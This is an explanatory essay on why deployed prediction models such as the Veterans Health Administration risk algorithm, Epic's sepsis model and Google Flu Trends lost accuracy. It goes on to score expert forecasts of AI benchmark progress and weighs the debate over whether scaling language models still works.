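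If the inputs and outcomes keep exactly the same distribution, a fixed model's expected error doesn't change over time. Vela and colleagues argue that aging is distinct from drift in the data because two models can age differently on the same data, but their results are better evidence that models differ in their sensitivity to changes too small to notice in a chart. The 91% figure also depends on the choice of datasets. For example, a decision-tree method such as random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one in its training year and will fail if the price rises past that.

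*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration built on data from 2016 and deployed in January 2019. The algorithm estimates how likely each of more than 5 million patients is to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days, and the agency treats the top tenth as high-risk. The researchers recalculated the scores for each December and compared them with what happened to the patients.

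| Scores from December | Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | Share of these patients the algorithm had flagged | Share of flagged patients who were admitted or died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

The last column fell by 4 percentage points, equivalent to about 18,000 more false alarms. Kolla and colleagues link this to the pandemic, which changed how often patients visited clinics, had tests or used telehealth. But about two-thirds of the fall had already appeared in the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcomes ran only to March 2020.

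Most of the fall happened because fewer patients were admitted or died. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, so when there are fewer admissions and deaths, more of the flagged patients must be false alarms. If it had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the last column would still have fallen to 14%. The algorithm ranked patients about as well as before, but staff who followed up flagged patients found fewer who needed help.

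Some clinical models decline only a little. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, published in 2026, used new patients to test a model that predicts death after surgery. The drop in performance was statistically significant but modest, and performance remained high even though the original data had included outpatients and the new test covered only inpatients.

### The Epic sepsis model

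A model can also perform worse than reported because its developer tested it on an easier problem. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh and colleagues measured 0.63.

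The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

The gap arose mainly from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh and colleagues used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later suspicion that some of the model's inputs, such as blood tests, reflect what doctors already suspect. Such inputs can let a model score well without helping doctors.

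The results also varied between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

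Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had made this adjustment. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were a fair guide this time.

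The AUCs did not show which score should trigger an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these settings, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. If each score were judged separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or receive far more alerts than it expected, even with a good AUC.

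### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness one or two weeks before official figures came out. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that matched best. Among so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which also rise in winter.

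The service matched the official figures closely at first. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Google recalibrated it, and its estimates for the second wave were better. But in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was at one point more than twice the official level, and it put the peak three weeks late. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

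Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than alarming news about flu. In 2011 Google began recommending related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. The service counted the resulting searches as signs of flu. Alarming news may also have led healthy people to search for flu, but it can't easily explain two years of errors, and earlier scares hadn't caused similar problems.

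Comparing Google Flu Trends with a simple forecast would have revealed the problem early. A forecast based on the season and official figures a couple of weeks old had about a third less error. Combining the two reduced the error by a further quarter, so the searches contained useful information. According to the review *Social media*, Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### What monitoring can detect, and when

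Some warning signs need no outcomes, and others take months to appear.

| What to measure | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and ranges of the inputs | At once | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Agreement between several models | At once | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Share of cases flagged | At once | Any change, if the model always flags a fixed share |
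| Accuracy and false alarms | After the outcomes | The effect of people reacting to the model |

The early signs are weak evidence of a decline. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years despite large seasonal changes in the data, so an alarm based only on the inputs would have been false. In the veterans' case, 19 inputs had changed considerably by 2020, but removing the changed or most influential inputs and retraining the algorithm did not reduce the decline.

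Outcomes give better evidence but take longer to collect. Suppose a hospital uses a model like the veterans' one, flags 100 patients a month, and the share of its warnings that are correct falls from 18% to 14%. The hospital needs about 1,300 flagged patients from before the fall and 1,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The later group takes 13 months to collect, and the last patients' outcomes take another 90 days. The Veterans Health Administration has far more patients, but it also has to wait 90 days for outcomes.

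Reactions to a model's predictions can bias the recorded outcomes in either direction. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of these cases. The records then show 10 correct warnings instead of 30. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such treatments confounding medical interventions. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may start to rate similar patients as low risk.

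A model's alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. An alert that prompts these orders can therefore cause a patient to be counted who otherwise would not have been, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

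A hospital can avoid both biases by calculating the scores for a trial period without showing them to doctors. Wong and colleagues could not do this with both versions at once, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial also delays any benefit and covers only the conditions during the trial. The veterans' algorithm's performance did not decline significantly from 2016 to 2018, so a backtest on those years would have given no warning of the fall in the first year of use.

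## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Researchers can't backtest a method that nobody has tried at full scale, so they also rely on judgement. We can score judgement like any other forecasting rule if the forecaster specifies a question, a date and a number.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known rule for picking methods that will last comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped to develop reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The general methods pull ahead as compute becomes far cheaper, but the available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system in the short term. He names two such general methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

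| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Features of the game, to avoid searching | Search combined with learning from self-play, 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
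| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep networks with few built-in assumptions |

Sutton chose these cases in 2019, when he already knew which side had won. A fairer test would list the general methods that researchers were promoting at some earlier date and count how many succeeded. The perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s that learned from experience, would have looked like a failure for decades. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, hand-coded rules had displaced this approach by 1971. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point out that the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but only became effective in the 2010s, with larger datasets and faster processors. Someone who followed Sutton's rule in 1985 would have waited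 about 25 years to be proved right. For a three-year project, built-in knowledge might have been the better choice, and Sutton says it always helps in the short term.

The rule is also hard to apply in advance because methods can be more or less general. Sutton allows convolution in his vision example, but convolution relies on an assumption about images. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that general methods keep winning, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks how wide a range of problems they suit. For the team with two methods, the rule probably favours neither, since both learn from data and can use more compute. It would not have helped anyone choose between LSTMs and transformers either.

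### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

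Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, so the forecast for 2025 had nearly come true three years early. The MMLU forecast was also too low, at 57.1% against a result of about 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecast, and resistance to adversarial examples somewhat more slowly.

The forecast for MATH missed by so much because of one model, Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. Its developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. One question with one closing date is therefore a poor test of a forecaster. The forecast for June 2023 is better evidence. The best score by then was 69.6%, which was 49 points above the forecast.

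Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which might have made their ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and its forecasters didn't have that limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Some forecasters did much better once they had seen Minerva's result. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt found that he had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger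 models usually train on more data. He notes that two questions are too few to establish that he is a good forecaster.

### The Olympiad question

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute checked the forecasts for the 38 questions whose answers were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of four AI questions.

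| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If an event given a 2.3% chance happens, that alone doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent tests would be, because better language models probably contributed to all of them.

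The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, and simple rules tend to do well on such questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad result.

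### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts from around the start of 2025 were closer. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. The second column includes the scores of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just announced.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
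|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Some respondents were wrong about Cybench because they expected developers not to publish high scores in cybersecurity. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138, or about 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If correct solutions always fail those tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, less than the median forecast.

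The respondents were not typical experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Even with so many expecting rapid progress, the respondents forecast only $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the result was $30.4 billion.

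The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel surveys 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the 2030 forecast now looks much too low.

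In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the error was small in absolute terms. The 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

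Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Doubling every four months, as in more recent trends, would have given about 6.4 hours by December.

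In most of the large errors on benchmarks, models did better than forecast. Some forecasters' errors shrank, as Steinhardt's did after Minerva, and the AI Digest survey was far more accurate than the 2021 contest. But the survey used different people and looked only a year ahead, and the forecasts of the Institute's panel were again too low at the end of 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one forecaster's mid-January prediction for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

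The choice of questions may explain part of this bias. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which current models do badly, and a score near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. The questions are also about the best score by any method, so the team could not tell from even an accurate forecast which of its own two methods to choose.

### Whether scaling has stopped working

Since late 2024 researchers have also argued about whether making models larger still helps. They often confuse the claim that larger pre-training runs have stopped bringing much improvement with the claim that language models can't reach human-level ability by getting larger, however much they improve.

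In November 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that larger pre-training runs were giving developers smaller gains than they had hoped for. The reports described a slowdown but did not forecast how long it would last. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss figures fit the reports until 2026, when the loss fell steeply. Anyone who took the reports to mean that pre-training had reached its limit was shown to be wrong within two years.

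Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that compute is bringing less reliable gains, according to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the pre-training loss, and that results on actual tasks are much less regular. The comparison between models shows that methods and data have improved, but not that a larger version of Aya 23 would be no better. Testing that would require training a larger model by the same method. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute, because a small model can train on far more text. In Dubach's account, Hooker sets no deadline for her conclusion.

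The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that GPT-5 improved only marginally on GPT-4, which he sees as diminishing returns. The loss figures support him on pre-training, but METR's time horizon rose sixtyfold between the two models. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus counts two more failures. Meta's latest model had disappointed the company, and Elon Musk had said that xAI was "not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. These cases show that heavy spending doesn't guarantee a leading model. They are weak evidence about scaling itself, because the companies may have made mistakes with data, engineering or management, and nobody tested the same method at two sizes.

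Marcus had already urged the field in 2020 to work on models of how the world works and on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim before he left the company in 2025: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Transformer describes his alternative, a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. It would learn partly by acting and observing the consequences. A robot using an early version moved objects it had not seen before.

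A common argument for such alternatives is that people need much less experience to learn than current systems do. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. However, Waymo's system isn't a language model, and a teenager has spent years learning about moving objects before the first driving lesson. The comparison shows that current systems learn inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become very capable with enough data.

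Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He gave no test for whether the change had happened. OpenAI credits both research and compute for its lower loss in 2026, which fits both his description and the view that scaling still works.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to LeCun and other sceptics in a talk at Stanford. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said it was misguided to bet against further scaling and pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. He also conceded that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. Both men have a financial interest in the outcome, since Altman runs OpenAI and LeCun has founded a company to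 develop his alternative.

The mathematical result is evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what people already know. It doesn't refute LeCun, who could accept every gain so far and still expect the models to keep lacking some human abilities. A real plateau in pre-training wouldn't prove him right either, because reinforcement learning or another kind of training might still improve the same models.

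### Which claims could turn out false

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into two versions. In the weak version, a model's loss on held-out data falls as a power of compute. They consider this easy to falsify, because the loss might stop falling as compute grows. They also consider it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss mainly because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can falsify this version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If one model shows no new abilities, a supporter can always expect them in a larger one.

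The weak version is harder to falsify than they suggest if researchers may refit the curve. When the loss levels off, researchers can raise the estimated floor and keep the power law. The test is strict only if they fix the constants in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They also need to know how much compute each model used. OpenAI has not published this for its recent models, so the flat stretch in its loss figures doesn't refute a scaling law.

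To make the strong version testable, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend naming the exact ability before training the larger model, registering the prediction and using several kinds of score. They also want a theory of why a model of a given size should have that ability. A test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure a shared ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that this holds for language models taking IQ tests. Ruan and co-authors found that benchmark scores do rise together across models, but that doesn't show that a combined score measures what an IQ test measures in people.

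LeCun's claim could be shown to be false, but only if people agree on what counts as human-level ability and as "just" scaling. If a developer added a new memory system to a language model and the model then matched people at everything, both sides could claim to have been right. The opposite claim, that scaling will eventually reach human-level ability, can't be shown to be false by any particular date.

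The Institute's panel uses a more precise definition of artificial general intelligence. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

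The panel decides the answer, so the forecast is partly about what other experts will say. This was also true of an earlier question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Readers objected that the Institute had presented predictions about the panel's future opinion as plain probabilities, and the Institute corrected the wording, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.
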